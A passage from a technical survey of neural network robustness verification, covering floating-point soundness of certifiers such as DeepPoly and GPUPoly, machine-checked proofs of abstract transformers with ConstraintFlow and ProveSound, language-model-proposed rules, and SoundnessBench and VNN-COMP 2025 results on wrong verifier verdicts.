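Murray's experiments give a rough idea of the risk for networks trained in the ordinary way. Murray examined a certifier that calculates exactly, so only the network's rounding could cause an error. An unrestricted search on three ordinary image classifiers found false certificates, but only for perturbations between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶ in Euclidean distance. Murray also attacked every test image certified at the distances normally used, from 0.141 to 0.3, and found no permitted change that altered the running network's classification. The attack is not exhaustive, so such changes may exist.

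Murray then altered the weights of the three networks to amplify their rounding errors. The MNIST network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of its 10,000 test images. For 24 of these certified images, Murray found a permitted change that altered the label. The Fashion MNIST network, which classifies pictures of clothing, had 204 such images, and the CIFAR-10 network had 370, or 7.9% of its certified images. In real arithmetic, which the certifier assumes, the altered networks were almost the same as the originals.

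### Are DeepZ and DeepPoly sound in floating point?

The developers of DeepZ and DeepPoly claimed from the start that both handle floating-point arithmetic soundly. The documentation for *ERAN*, the ETH Zurich software that contains both, repeats the claim but excludes the external solver that two of its other analyses, RefineZono and RefinePoly, use for extra precision. Singh, Laurel and colleagues also claim floating-point soundness in their 2025 survey. Szász and colleagues conclude that no verifier they know of is practically sound.

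Part of the disagreement is about which executions "floating point" covers. DeepPoly's published concretisation consists of vectors of floating-point numbers, so its designers evidently meant to bound the values a machine computes. But the soundness theorems in the 2019 paper are for real arithmetic. The section on rounding modifies the rules without proving a new theorem. Its rule for back-substitution regroups terms but shows no extra term for the network's own rounding.

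The software may do more than the published rules specify. Murray lists DeepZ and DeepPoly among the verifiers that are sound for a network's floating-point execution, and describes the rounding terms that GPUPoly, the GPU version of DeepPoly, attaches to each product. But the guarantee depends on the floating-point format. GPUPoly has separate settings for networks that run in double and single precision, and a proof made with the double-precision setting does not apply to a network deployed in single precision.

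Jia and Rinard took a middle position in 2020. They accepted that the bounds in DeepZ and DeepPoly account for rounding when the network computes each neuron as a direct sum of products. Winograd convolution or a less precise number format would invalidate the guarantee or require a new analysis. They recommended that every sound verifier state which implementations its results cover. On this reading, the claim for DeepPoly is compatible with the result of Szász and colleagues, because the claim concerns a standard execution and the result concerns every environment where the network might run. A user who does not know how the deployed software adds its numbers cannot rely on the claim for DeepPoly.

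### Following one order or covering them all

The most direct remedy is to make the verifier use the same order of operations and precision as the deployed network. This requires software that keeps the order fixed, which rules out some of the fastest implementations, and the proof no longer applies when the network moves to other hardware.

There are too many possible orders of addition to check each one separately. Three numbers can be added in three essentially different ways, four in 15, and ten in 34,459,425. A neuron in the first layer of a digit classifier may add 784 products. Szász and colleagues argue that practical soundness is much harder to compute than theoretical soundness.

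A general error bound avoids the enumeration. Let u be the largest relative error of one rounding, which is 2⁻²⁴ for single precision. If a neuron adds n products wⱼxⱼ, then whatever the order, and provided that nothing overflows, the result differs from the exact sum by at most

((1 + u)ⁿ − 1) × (|w₁x₁| + … + |wₙxₙ|),

plus a tiny amount for products too small for the format to store accurately. With n = 784 the first factor is about 0.00005. The bound is useful when the products are of moderate size and poor when large products cancel. For 2²⁴, 1 and −2²⁴, it allows an error of about 6, so a verifier could say only that the result is between −5 and 7. The true results are 0 and 1.

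### Exact arithmetic, fixed point and whole programs

Another approach is to remove the discrepancy. Some mixed-integer programming solvers use exact fractions, but Jia and Rinard see several obstacles. Nobody had studied whether such solvers can handle the amount of arithmetic in a network, and the calculations that prepare the problem for the solver would also have to be exact. Most importantly, the verdict would apply only to a network that also runs in exact arithmetic, which no deep learning library they knew of provides. They consider a solver with outward rounding more practical, though it still has to account for the details of the deployed software.

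Murray describes one such tool, FMIPVerify, which uses mixed-integer programming and accounts for the network's floating-point errors. Its published tests used images shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels and networks about a tenth the size of Murray's.

Fixed-point arithmetic changes the network instead of the verifier. Every number is a whole multiple of a fixed step, so the machine can add the numbers as integers. Addition is exact and its order does not matter, unless a result is too large for the format. Multiplication may still require rounding to a multiple of the step, but a verifier can reproduce this because the rounding rule and the points where it applies are known.

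Jia and Rinard suggest getting a similar effect on floating-point hardware by restricting all activations to multiples of a step s₀ and all weights to multiples of s₁. Each exact sum of products is then a multiple of s₀s₁. If the implementation's error is at most E and s₀s₁ is greater than 2E, rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple recovers the exact value. For example, if s₀s₁ is 0.01 and E is 0.004, a computed 0.2937 rounds to the exact value, 0.29. Every implementation within that error bound gives the same answer, so a proof about one applies to the others.

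The extreme case is a binarised network, which restricts weights and activations to two values. Sound and complete verifiers exist for these networks. But coarsely quantising a trained network produces a different function, which may be less accurate and needs its own proof. Jia and Rinard noted in 2020 that robust training of binarised networks had received comparatively little study.

One can also translate the network into a C program and give it to a general program verifier that models floating-point or fixed-point arithmetic bit by bit. The verifier analyses the code that will run, including its order of additions. Murray reports that this works only for small networks. A benchmark collection for this approach includes networks with up to 170,000 parameters, and existing program verifiers solve few of its problems.

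### A separate allowance for rounding

Murray's own method, from 2026, scales better. It is one of a family of certifiers that use Lipschitz constants. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance d never changes the output by more than Ld. The margin m(x) is the winning class's score at x minus a competitor's. If m has Lipschitz constant L and m(x) is greater than Lε, the competitor cannot win anywhere within distance ε of x. A certifier calculates L once for each pair of classes, and then only has to run the network on x and compare m(x) with Lε.

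The network as a machine runs it has no useful Lipschitz constant, because rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray therefore keeps the constant of the real-arithmetic network and bounds the effect of rounding separately. Write m̂ for the margin that the machine computes, E₀ for a bound on the difference between m̂ and m at x, and E₁ for a bound that holds throughout the region. For any x′ within ε of x,

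m̂(x′) ≥ m(x′) − E₁ ≥ m(x) − Lε − E₁ ≥ m̂(x) − E₀ − Lε − E₁.

The first and last steps convert between computed and exact margins, and the middle step uses the Lipschitz constant. The certifier accepts x if the final expression is positive for every competing class. With L = 1, ε = 0.3 and both error bounds at 0.01, a margin of 0.31 passes the real-arithmetic test but fails this one.

The certifier calculates the error bounds layer by layer. If D bounds the error entering a layer, then αD + β bounds the error leaving it, where α limits how much the layer can amplify an existing error and β covers the rounding in the layer itself. Murray uses the general bound for sums, so the result does not depend on the order of addition. The bound fails if a number exceeds the largest value the format can store, so at each layer the certifier first checks that this cannot happen anywhere in the region.

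These worst cases accumulate, and Murray offers a way to reduce them before deployment. The user runs the same weights in double precision at x and measures how far the single-precision values differ. The double-precision run has rounding error too, but adding the tiny bound on that error to the measured difference gives a valid and usually much smaller E₀. The sizes of the values in the double-precision run also help tighten E₁.

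Murray compared the method with GPUPoly. The table shows the percentage of test images that the network classifies correctly and the tool certifies, first for exact arithmetic and then allowing for single-precision rounding. Two of the datasets are versions of EMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters and digits.

| Network | Murray, exact | Murray, single | GPUPoly, exact | GPUPoly, single |
|---|---|---|---|---|
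| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 96.73 |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 17.49 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 3.00 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37 | 75.01 | 74.46 | 52.13 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25 | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.69 |

The comparison favours GPUPoly in two ways. Its regions are boxes that fit inside Murray's balls, so it has less to prove, and for the last column Murray modified it to count only part of the single-precision rounding. In the single-precision setting that its developers supply, it certified 90.46% on MNIST and at most 0.02% on each of the others. Its allowances for rounding attach to every product and grow through the layers, while Murray's method subtracts one total from the final margin. (Both sets of figures depend on how the networks were trained, and Murray's networks came from a method designed for Lipschitz certification.)

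Murray's figure for the CIFAR-10 network is 35.95% with the double-precision measurements and 16.96% without them. The measurements recover more than half of the loss caused by requiring practical soundness. In half precision, which has only 11 significant binary digits, both tools certify nothing.

Murray's certifier rejected every false certificate found in the earlier experiments, including those for the altered weights. Its guarantee covers standard floating-point arithmetic, but some common software does not follow that standard. For instance, TensorFlow replaces extremely small numbers with zero in single precision. Murray works out the changed constants for that case but leaves specialised GPU routines and low-precision accelerators to future work.

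### Interval analysis for a floating-point network

One can take the floating-point network itself as the function f instead of treating rounding as an error. Hwang, Lee and colleagues do this in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025), where γ maps the interval [a, b] to the set of floating-point numbers between a and b. Their abstract addition rounds both endpoints to the nearest floating-point number, as the network does. For (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ it returns [0, 0], which matches the machine's result. Outward rounding is unnecessary because the interval no longer has to contain the real-number sum.

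With these definitions the familiar condition holds for a whole network ν and every box B:

ν(γ(B)) ⊆ γ(ν#(B)).

The proof depends on the order of addition, which Hwang and colleagues define as left to right for every sum. If the deployed software adds in another order, ν is a different function and the inclusion may fail.

Floating-point networks also avoid a limit that applies to real-number ones. Mirman and colleagues proved that for some simple classification tasks, no ReLU network allows interval analysis to prove every true robustness property. Hwang and colleagues showed that for any target function with inputs between −1 and 1, some floating-point network gives interval bounds equal to the exact minimum and maximum of the rounded target on every box. Mirman and colleagues' proof relied on continuity, but a floating-point network can be positive at one number and negative at the next,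 with no input between them. There are also only finitely many inputs and boxes for which the bounds must be exact.

The construction could not simply copy the ones for real numbers. An earlier proof, for example, calculates the smaller of two numbers x and y as half of

ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(−x − y) − ReLU(x − y) − ReLU(y − x).

In single precision, 1 + 2⁻²⁴ rounds to 1. To prove their theorem, Hwang and colleagues had to control every such rounding error and keep all intermediate values within the range of the format. The theorem holds even when the activation function returns its input unchanged, because rounding makes the layers slightly non-linear. In real arithmetic, such a network can compute only affine maps.

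It follows that if a robust floating-point classifier exists, some network makes the same predictions and can be proved robust by interval analysis. The difficulty is finding such a network by training, as with the similar theorem for real-number networks. Hwang and colleagues cite accuracies of over 99% for the best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers and under 63% for the best provably robust ones.

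## 2024 to 2026: soundness proofs checked by machine

Until 2024, researchers wrote the soundness proof for each new transformer by hand. Mistakes can go unnoticed, as the gap in DeepPoly's proof for the sigmoid shows. Programmers also change the rules after publication to make them faster. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* describes an implementation of DeepPoly that stores and reuses bounds from earlier layers. A faster variant stops back-substitution after two layers instead of continuing to the input. Both changes alter the mathematics, so the original proof does not cover them.

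Verifying a verifier's code directly is hard because the main libraries run to thousands of lines that mix the rules with pointer arithmetic. The proof also has to hold for every network the verifier might receive. For one known network, a program can represent each neuron and weight by an unknown and run the verifier on the unknowns. To cover all networks of 10,000 neurons this way, the program would have to allow for about 10⁸ possible connections, far too many for current solvers.

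### DeepPoly in thirteen lines

In *ConstraintFlow*, Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2024) presented a language of the same name in which a designer writes only the mathematics of a verifier, separate from the code that implements it. DeepPoly takes 13 lines in this language, compared with thousands in an existing C implementation.

The designer first lists what the verifier stores for each neuron and what the entries mean. For DeepPoly, the entries are the bounds l, u, L and U, and the constraints l ≤ y ≤ u and L ≤ y ≤ U on the neuron's value y define γ. The designer then writes one transformer for each operation, such as ReLU or an affine map. Each transformer calculates the four entries of the output neuron from those of its inputs. The final line gives the order in which the verifier visits the neurons, which can affect precision but not soundness, because the analysis only composes sound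 transformers.

Linear expressions are ordinary values in ConstraintFlow, so a designer can add two of them or replace every term of one with the result of a function. To express back-substitution, the designer uses `traverse`, which repeats such a replacement until a stopping condition holds.

### A small network that stands for all of them

ProveSound, which the same group published in 2025, gives the language a formal semantics and checks the transformers automatically. Its soundness condition is equivalent to the one from 1977. A transformer changes the entries of one neuron and reads those of only a few others, so ProveSound builds a "symbolic DNN" that contains just these neurons, with unknowns for all their values, bounds and coefficients. It assumes nothing about the rest of the network, so every place where the transformer could apply, in any architecture, is an instance of the symbolic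 DNN.

One of the paper's examples is a ReLU rule that does some back-substitution in advance. Let x be the ReLU's input, l its concrete lower bound, and y = max(0, x) the output. When l ≥ 0, DeepPoly normally uses x as both linear bounds on y. The new rule instead takes U, the upper linear bound on x, and replaces each neuron in it with a bound on that neuron. This makes the analysis faster but slightly less precise.

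The symbolic network starts with x and y. Because the rule operates on the individual terms of U, ProveSound expands U to r₀ + r₁v₁ + r₂v₂ and adds the neurons v₁ and v₂, which could be anywhere earlier in the network. If L₁ and U₁ are the linear bounds on v₁, the rule replaces r₁v₁ with r₁U₁ when r₁ ≥ 0 and with r₁L₁ when r₁ < 0. It replaces r₂v₂ in the same way, which gives the new upper bound U′.

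ProveSound then asks Z3, a solver for logical formulas about numbers, whether the conclusion below follows from the four premises for all values of the unknowns:

- The values of x, v₁, v₂ and y satisfy the bounds stored for them before the step.
- y = max(0, x).
- l ≥ 0, which selects this case of the rule.
- The new entries l′, u′, L′ and U′ have the values that the rule prescribes.
- Conclusion: l′ ≤ y ≤ u′ and L′ ≤ y ≤ U′.

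The first premise is that the point lies in γ(a), the second applies f and the fourth applies f#. The conclusion is that the output lies in γ(f#(a)). Z3 searches for numbers that satisfy the premises but not the conclusion, and here there are none. The upper linear bound holds because y = x, since x ≥ l ≥ 0, and x ≤ r₀ + r₁v₁ + r₂v₂ ≤ U′, since no replacement lowers a term.

If the designer mistakenly used the lower bounds on v₁ and v₂, Z3 could return a counterexample with U = v₁, x = v₁ = 1, L₁ = 0 and U₁ = 2. The faulty rule gives an upper bound of U′ = 0, but y = 1.

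For DeepPoly's standard rule with l < 0 < u, the solver has to establish the inequalities of Lemma 4.1, which Singh, Gehr and colleagues had proved by hand. (The published code for this rule tests for l > 0 and u < 0. An input with l = u = 0 therefore reaches the third case and causes a division by zero. The paper's text uses l ≥ 0 and u ≤ 0, which avoids this.)

Back-substitution must be handled differently because the number of rounds of replacements depends on the depth of the network. The designer supplies an invariant, a statement that should hold before and after every round. For the lower bound on a neuron y, the invariant is e ≤ y, where e is the current expression. ProveSound checks that the invariant holds at the start, when e equals y, and that one round preserves it. By induction, it then holds after any number of rounds. As with widening, the designer can guess the invariant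 because ProveSound checks it.

### Results and limits

ProveSound confirmed the published rules for boxes, DeepPoly, CROWN, DeepZ, RefineZono, the hybrid zonotope domain and Vegas, a verifier that works forwards and backwards through a network. To test whether it catches errors, the researchers inserted random bugs, such as replacing a plus with a minus or a lower bound with an upper one. ProveSound detected them, in some cases only after a long search. The table gives Z3's time in seconds to prove the correct rule and to refute a faulty one.

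| Domain | ReLU, proof | Affine, proof | Affine, refutation | Max pooling, proof | Max pooling, refutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 0.5 | 541 | 184 | 4 | 0.3 |
| DeepPoly and CROWN | 1.5 | 890 | 10 | 197 | 1,396 |
| DeepZ | 0.5 | 855 | 833 | 365 | 1,781 |
| RefineZono | 1.0 | 330 | 153 | 376 | 1,452 |

These times are for checking a rule once. They do not affect how fast a verifier runs on a network.

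The procedure limits how many neurons a rule may take as inputs and how long the linear expressions may be, but it does not limit the number of layers. For the times in the table, both limits were 2,048 for affine layers and 10 for max pooling. The affine proof at 2,048 does not cover the first fully connected layer of a CIFAR-10 network, which has 3,072 inputs. The researchers also ran the affine checks with limits of up to 8,192, which allows more than 64 million weights in a layer.

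Within the limits, ProveSound can prove every sound rule that uses neither `traverse` nor an external solver, though its running time grows doubly exponentially in the worst case. A sound rule that uses `traverse` may fail the check if the designer's invariant is too weak. ProveSound does not handle sigmoid and tanh because they involve exponentials, for which the problem of deciding soundness may be undecidable. It therefore cannot check the rule whose published proof had a gap.

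A single check can cover a whole family of rules. The researchers used ProveSound to prove that ((1 + s)/2)x is a sound lower bound for an unstable ReLU for every s in [−1, 1]. These bounds have the same slopes as those in Lemma 4.1.

Machine checking also makes small improvements easy to try. DeepPoly's rule for max pooling is exact if one input's lower bound exceeds the upper bounds of all the others. Singh and colleagues weakened "exceeds" to "is at least". With inputs in [0, 1], [1, 2] and [2, 3], the maximum is always the third input, but the old condition fails because 2 does not exceed 2. The solver confirmed that the new rule is sound.

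ProveSound proves the soundness of the rule as written in ConstraintFlow, in exact real arithmetic. A user still has to trust the Python program that writes the queries, Z3, and a pen-and-paper theorem that extends results from the symbolic network to all networks within the limits. The designer's constraints must also express the intended meaning of γ. The proof does not cover hand-written libraries such as ERAN, which may implement the same rule incorrectly.

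### Rules proposed by a language model

Because soundness can be checked automatically, a rule can come from any source. Gu and colleagues had large language models write abstract transformers in ConstraintFlow. The prompt describes the operation, the domain and ConstraintFlow's grammar, and includes two verified rules as examples. The model returns several candidates. A conventional program checks each for syntax and type errors, and a second model tries to repair any that fail. ProveSound then either proves a candidate sound, which ends the search, or returns counterexamples for the next prompt.

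Most early candidates are unsound, so Gu and colleagues identify the nearly sound ones with a cost function that measures how far the true outputs fall outside the computed bounds. Their example is the hard sigmoid, which is 0 up to x = −3, rises in a straight line to 1 at x = 3 and stays there. One candidate used the line from (l, 0) to (u, 1) as both the lower and the upper bound, which for l = −4 and u = 4 is (x + 4)/8. At x = 3 the function is 1 but the line is only 0.875, so the upper bound fails by 0.125. The lower bound fails by the same amount at x = −3. The lines (x + 3)/7 and (x + 4)/7 would be sound lower and upper bounds.

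The program measures such violations at sample points, gives more weight to points where the function is steep, and takes the largest result over all the counterexamples as the candidate's score, here 0.023. It keeps the candidate with the lowest score and includes it in the next prompt. Sampling could miss a violation, but this would only misdirect the search, because a candidate still has to pass ProveSound.

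Gu and colleagues also prove that the search reaches a sound rule in finitely many steps if every step lowers the cost by at least a fixed amount. This condition is hard to guarantee because a language model may not keep finding better candidates. In practice, the program stops after a set number of attempts.

Of the four models Gu and colleagues tested in 2025, only GPT-5 found a sound rule for the hard sigmoid without counterexamples. GPT-4o needed a few rounds, and Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4 needed more. ProveSound's evaluation had already included a sound DeepPoly rule for this function, although Gu and colleagues write that none existed before.

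They then used GPT-5's rules to verify image classifiers. Where hand-written rules existed, GPT-5's proved exactly as many images robust, for example 95% on an MNIST network with the hard tanh activation. Results for other activations varied widely. On one CIFAR-10 network with the hard swish activation, the rule proved robustness for only 11.5% of correctly classified images, even though only one pixel could change.

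GPT-5 also wrote rules for three smooth functions that ProveSound cannot handle, and Gu and colleagues checked these by hand. One was GELU, which multiplies x by the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. GELU is not monotonic, since it falls from about −0.05 at x = −2 to about −0.17 at x = −0.75 and then rises. Their description of the rule nevertheless calls it monotonic and uses its values at l and u as the numeric bounds. For x in [−2, 1], these bounds are about [−0.05, 0.84], which excludes the output −0.17. The rule as described is therefore unsound, although its linear lower bound, 0.5x, is valid.

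### From a proved rule to a fast program

A rule that has been proved sound still has to be implemented in fast code. The Neuton compiler translates ConstraintFlow specifications into programs that process whole layers at once. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) presents Scepter, which makes these programs faster by doing part of the work in advance.

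Their example is a network with seven inputs, a width-3 convolution, a ReLU layer and another width-3 convolution, which leaves three outputs. The lower and upper linear bounds on the outputs each have 3 × 7 = 21 input coefficients, but each output depends on only five consecutive inputs, so at most 15 coefficients can be non-zero, whatever the weights. Neuton's program recomputes such patterns during every analysis, between numerical calculations. Scepter computes them once for each architecture and generates a program for the remaining arithmetic. That program can be reused for other weights and input regions, including the many small regions that arise when a verifier splits a problem.

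Singh and colleagues prove that Scepter's specialised program computes the same bounds as the general one in exact arithmetic. If the general program's bounds contain every output, the specialised program's bounds do too. The theorem does not show that the original rule is sound; ProveSound checks that. It also does not cover rounding, which may differ between the two programs when a compiler combines operations.

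On graphics processors, Scepter was on average 11.9 to 44.4 times as fast as Neuton, depending on the analysis. It ran DeepPoly on VGG-16, an image classifier with 13.6 million neurons, while none of the other DeepPoly implementations in the comparison finished on a network with more than about 968,000 neurons. Finishing an analysis does not mean that the bounds were tight enough to prove anything. But in a test with input splitting, Scepter proved 68 properties, each within 25 seconds, on which the same procedure timed out when it used auto_LiRPA, an established library.

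### Proofs about a verifier's own code

Another approach is to prove the program correct instead of the rule. James Tobler, Hira Taqdees Syeda and Toby Murray did this in 2025 for a certifier based on Lipschitz constants. They wrote it in Dafny, a programming language that uses Z3 to check that code meets the programmer's stated conditions. Earlier certifiers of this kind estimated the constants by power iteration, which can underestimate them and so lead to false certificates. The proof covers the certifier's code and its calculation of the constants, but it treats the network's own arithmetic as exact.

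*Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (Davis, Sha and colleagues, 2026) applies Dafny to one part of VERAPAK. VERAPAK cuts the input region into boxes, searches them for counterexamples and passes boxes to another verifier, such as ERAN. If the boxes left a gap, VERAPAK could report a region as safe without examining all of it.

The proof is about a procedure that splits a box into d equal parts along each of M dimensions. It shows that the procedure returns exactly dᴹ boxes, that each lies inside the original, that their interiors do not overlap, and that their volumes add up to the original volume. Together, these facts rule out gaps if the original box has positive volume. If a pixel is fixed, the box has zero volume, so comparing volumes cannot rule out gaps. But the proof also shows that the widths of the parts in each cut add up to the width of the interval,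 which is enough to rule them out.

Davis and colleagues also prove that VERAPAK stops. With real numbers, a program could keep cutting a box on the boundary between two classes forever. The smallest positive single-precision number is 2⁻¹⁴⁹, so an interval of width 1 can be halved at most 149 times. The model uses this bound to set a finite limit on successive cuts for each region. For an image with 784 pixels, the limit is 784 × 149 = 116,816, so the theorem rules out an infinite loop but does not guarantee an answer in a practical amount of time.

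Z3 checked the whole model, about 400 lines, in 2 minutes and 8 seconds. But the model is separate from VERAPAK, which is written in Python and computes in floating point. Rounding can leave gaps that the real-number proof rules out. For example, when the same formulas divide [0, 1] into ten parts in double precision, one part ends at 0.6 and the next starts at 0.6000000000000001, so the real numbers between these two values lie in neither part.

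Davis and colleagues compared the model with the program by generating 100,000 test regions and checking the Python output against the conditions they had proved. They found no violations, but the checks allow small numerical differences, so they would accept a gap like the one above. Users also have to trust NumPy's sorting function, which chooses the dimensions to cut, and above all the verifier that VERAPAK calls on each box, because the proof assumes that the sorting is correct and the verifier is sound.

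### Checking one verdict at a time

Even if nobody has proved a verifier's code correct, others can check its verdict if it outputs a certificate alongside the answer "proved". The certificate records the verifier's reasoning in a form that a much simpler program can check. For linear constraints, it can be a list of multipliers. For example, DeepPoly's upper bounds on y₁ and y₂ in the absolute-value network imply that y₁ + y₂ never exceeds 1. With multipliers 1 and 1, the checker adds the two bounds. The check does not depend on how the verifier found the multipliers, but the checker must also confirm that the two bounds hold for the network.

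Davis and colleagues describe a 2025 checker of this kind for Marabou, a complete verifier. The checker's developers wrote it and proved it correct in Imandra, a system for machine-checked proofs. Its users need to trust the checker and Imandra, but not Marabou's much larger code. The guarantee covers only the verdicts someone has checked, whereas the proof about VERAPAK's cutting procedure covers every run of the model.

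Other work verifies the network itself inside a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. The Rocq-NN-Roll prover (2026) does this in Rocq for hyperproperties, which relate several runs of a network.

### Proofs about a system that contains a network

The robustness of a network that controls a vehicle or a medical device matters because of what the whole system does. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, divide the proof that such a system is safe into two parts. A verifier proves that the network N has some property ψ, and a proof assistant checks a proof that the system is safe with any controller that has ψ. Together these imply that the system is safe with N.

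In their main example, a car drives along a straight road in a crosswind. Let p be its distance from the centre, v its sideways velocity and w the wind. At each time step the wind changes by at most 1, and the new position is p′ = p + v + w′. A sensor reads the position with an error of at most 0.25. The network receives the new reading s′ and the previous reading s, and the car adds the network's output N(s′, s) to its velocity. The property ψ is that whenever both readings lie between −3.25 and 3.25,

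|N(s′, s) + 2s′ − s| < 1.25.

This is a robustness property (X, C) in a slightly wider sense, because the allowed outputs depend on the input. It concerns a single run of the network, but it is enough to keep the car within 3 units of the centre forever. The proof is by induction, with |p + v + w| < 2 as the invariant. Since the wind changes by at most 1, |p′| < 3, so the new reading stays within the range that ψ covers. For the next step, v + w′ = p′ − p, and therefore

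p′ + v′ + w′ = 2p′ − p + N(s′, s).

ψ implies that N(s′, s) differs from s − 2s′ by less than 1.25. Replacing the readings with the true positions adds at most 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75. The sum is therefore below 2 in absolute value, and the invariant holds again.

Verifiers that follow the network and the car together, step by step, usually give guarantees only for a limited time. Daggitt and colleagues proved the guarantee for unlimited time in four proof assistants: Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. Their framework, Vehicle, translates a single statement of ψ into the languages of the verifier and each proof assistant. Earlier researchers had joined the two halves of such a proof by hand, so the halves could have referred to slightly different properties. In Rocq, Daggitt and colleagues also proved the safety of a medical device with a neural controller, modelled with differential equations.

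The proof assistant checks the argument about the car or the device, and this argument holds for every controller with property ψ. The evidence that the actual network has ψ still comes from the verifier. If the verifier wrongly reports that the network has ψ, the theorem remains correct but does not apply to that network.

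## 2024 to 2026: testing verifiers for wrong verdicts

Programmers can implement a sound method incorrectly, and a wrong "proved" verdict is hard to notice if nobody knows a counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) recounts a case from the 2023 verification competition VNN-COMP. One set of tasks concerned vision transformers, image classifiers with a more complicated architecture than convolutional networks. The proposers had made the tasks harder by removing the properties that a strong attack could refute. The verifier Marabou reported every remaining property as proved, and no other tool could refute any of them. Those proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems in Marabou's use of an external solver.

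### Networks with hidden counterexamples

Zhou and colleagues built a benchmark, SoundnessBench, to expose such errors. They chose inputs in advance and trained networks to misclassify them while classifying everything nearby correctly. Any verifier that "proves" robustness around one of these inputs is wrong. The counterexamples must be hard to find because many verifiers begin with a quick attack and, if it succeeds, return "refuted" without running the code that produces proofs.

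The data are synthetic. Each input is a list of 10, 25 or 75 random numbers between −1 and 1 with a random label, and each number may change by up to 0.2 or 0.5. Every network has ten inputs with a planted counterexample and ten without, so that developers cannot assume every property is false. A planted counterexample moves each number by at least 98% of the permitted amount, so it lies near a corner of the input region. With 25 numbers, the region has 2²⁵ corners.

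The training loss has two parts. Write r for the right label's score at the planted counterexample and w for the wrong label's score there. The first part is the average of

max(0, r − w + 0.01),

which reaches zero once the wrong label leads by 0.01. (The published formula takes r at the original input instead, which would not guarantee a misclassification and is probably a slip.) An ordinary loss would keep widening the lead, and Zhou and colleagues found that this made the counterexamples easier to find. The second part trains the network to resist attacks around all 20 inputs. Learning to resist a new attack often undid the resistance to earlier ones, so they kept the perturbations from the last 300 rounds of training. When they kept only the latest, the test networks had no hidden counterexamples at all.

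After training, they searched for the counterexamples with much stronger attacks. One of these, projected gradient descent, repeatedly changes the input in small steps to reduce the right label's lead. They ran it from 1,000 random starting points, with 5,000 steps from each. They discarded every property that an attack refuted, which left 206 of the 260 planted counterexamples, across nine architectures. Of the 26 networks, 22 kept at least seven of their ten. On two networks, they measured how far the planted inputs were from the nearest correctly classified input they could find. The average distances were 0.00026 and 0.00073, far smaller than the permitted changes of 0.5 and 0.2.

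### The bugs it exposed

Zhou and colleagues gave four verifiers 100 seconds per property. On two of the four networks with average pooling, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT reported every false property as proved when they split on neurons. When they split on inputs, they still made errors on both networks.

Average pooling replaces each block of numbers with its mean. The stride is the distance between the starts of neighbouring blocks. For four numbers in a row and blocks of two, a stride of 2 gives two means, while a stride of 1 gives three because the blocks overlap. auto_LiRPA, a library that both verifiers use to compute bounds, treated the stride as if it always equalled the block size and gave no warning when it didn't. In the terms of the 1977 theory, it then used an abstract transformer for a different function f. The library's developers fixed the mistake with the help of the test cases,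 and both verifiers adopted the correction.

The 2023 version of Marabou wrongly verified all ten false properties on a network with tanh activations, and 19 of 20 on two vision transformers. Its developers suspect a bug in how it interacts with the quadratic programming part of Gurobi, a commercial solver, but nobody has established the cause. The 2024 version did not have this error on the tanh network, but it no longer supports vision transformers. PyRAT, which does not support them either, produced no wrong proofs.

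The faulty versions also did well on the inputs without planted counterexamples. Marabou 2023 reported proving every vision transformer property for these inputs, while α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT proved none, so Marabou's result would have looked like a large advance on an ordinary benchmark.

Zhou and colleagues inserted errors into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to see how serious a bug must be before the benchmark detects it. In one test, the verifier shrank the input region and the bounds on each layer towards the values for the unperturbed input. On four convolutional networks, the first false proof appeared only at a shrinkage of between 26% and 50%. In another test, the verifier randomly discarded some of the new subproblems each time it split. It had to discard between 38% and 45% of them before it "proved" a false property. Zhou and colleagues present these results as evidence that the benchmark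 works, but the results also show that it can miss large errors. A verifier with loose bounds may be unable to prove a false property even after a bug has tightened them, and it then returns "unknown" or runs out of time.

### Conflicting verdicts in the competition

In VNN-COMP, a tool loses points for a false "proved" only if another tool supplies a valid counterexample. In 2025, the outcome depended heavily on what counted as valid. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports scores for the same answers under two rules. Under the strict rule, a counterexample counted only if the output violated the property when the organisers reran the network. The other rule allowed a discrepancy of 10⁻⁶, because rounding can make the same input give slightly different outputs on different hardware. The table shows four results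 that changed.

| Benchmark | Tool | Wrong results, strict | Wrong results, tolerant | Points, strict | Points, tolerant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoundnessBench | NeuralSAT | 0 | 12 | 420 | −1,500 |
| SoundnessBench | CORA | 0 | 18 | 180 | −2,700 |
| CIFAR-100 | NNV | 0 | 19 | 1,900 | −1,140 |
| safeNLP | SobolBox | 21 | 403 | 6,950 | −54,170 |

The competition's version of SoundnessBench had 50 properties, all false by construction. α,β-CROWN, whose developers had proposed the benchmark, refuted all 50 and received full points under both rules. Under the strict rule, which the official ranking used, NeuralSAT and CORA also earned points for reporting 12 and 18 of them, respectively, as proved. The organisers did not use the known answers in the scoring, though Kaulen and colleagues write that they will explore doing so in future.

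On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, NNV came first under the strict rule by reporting 190 of 200 properties as proved. α,β-CROWN had submitted counterexamples to 29 of the 200, so the two tools must have contradicted each other on at least 19. Under the tolerant rule, NNV lost points for 19 properties and kept its points for the other 171, although α,β-CROWN could prove only 100. NNV includes a method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain these results. SobolBox samples inputs and searches for extreme outputs, and its developer describes its "proved" verdicts as unsound.

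Across the regular benchmarks, the number of results counted as wrong rose from 62 under the strict rule to 495 under the tolerant one. SobolBox accounted for 437 of the 495, and α,β-CROWN for none.

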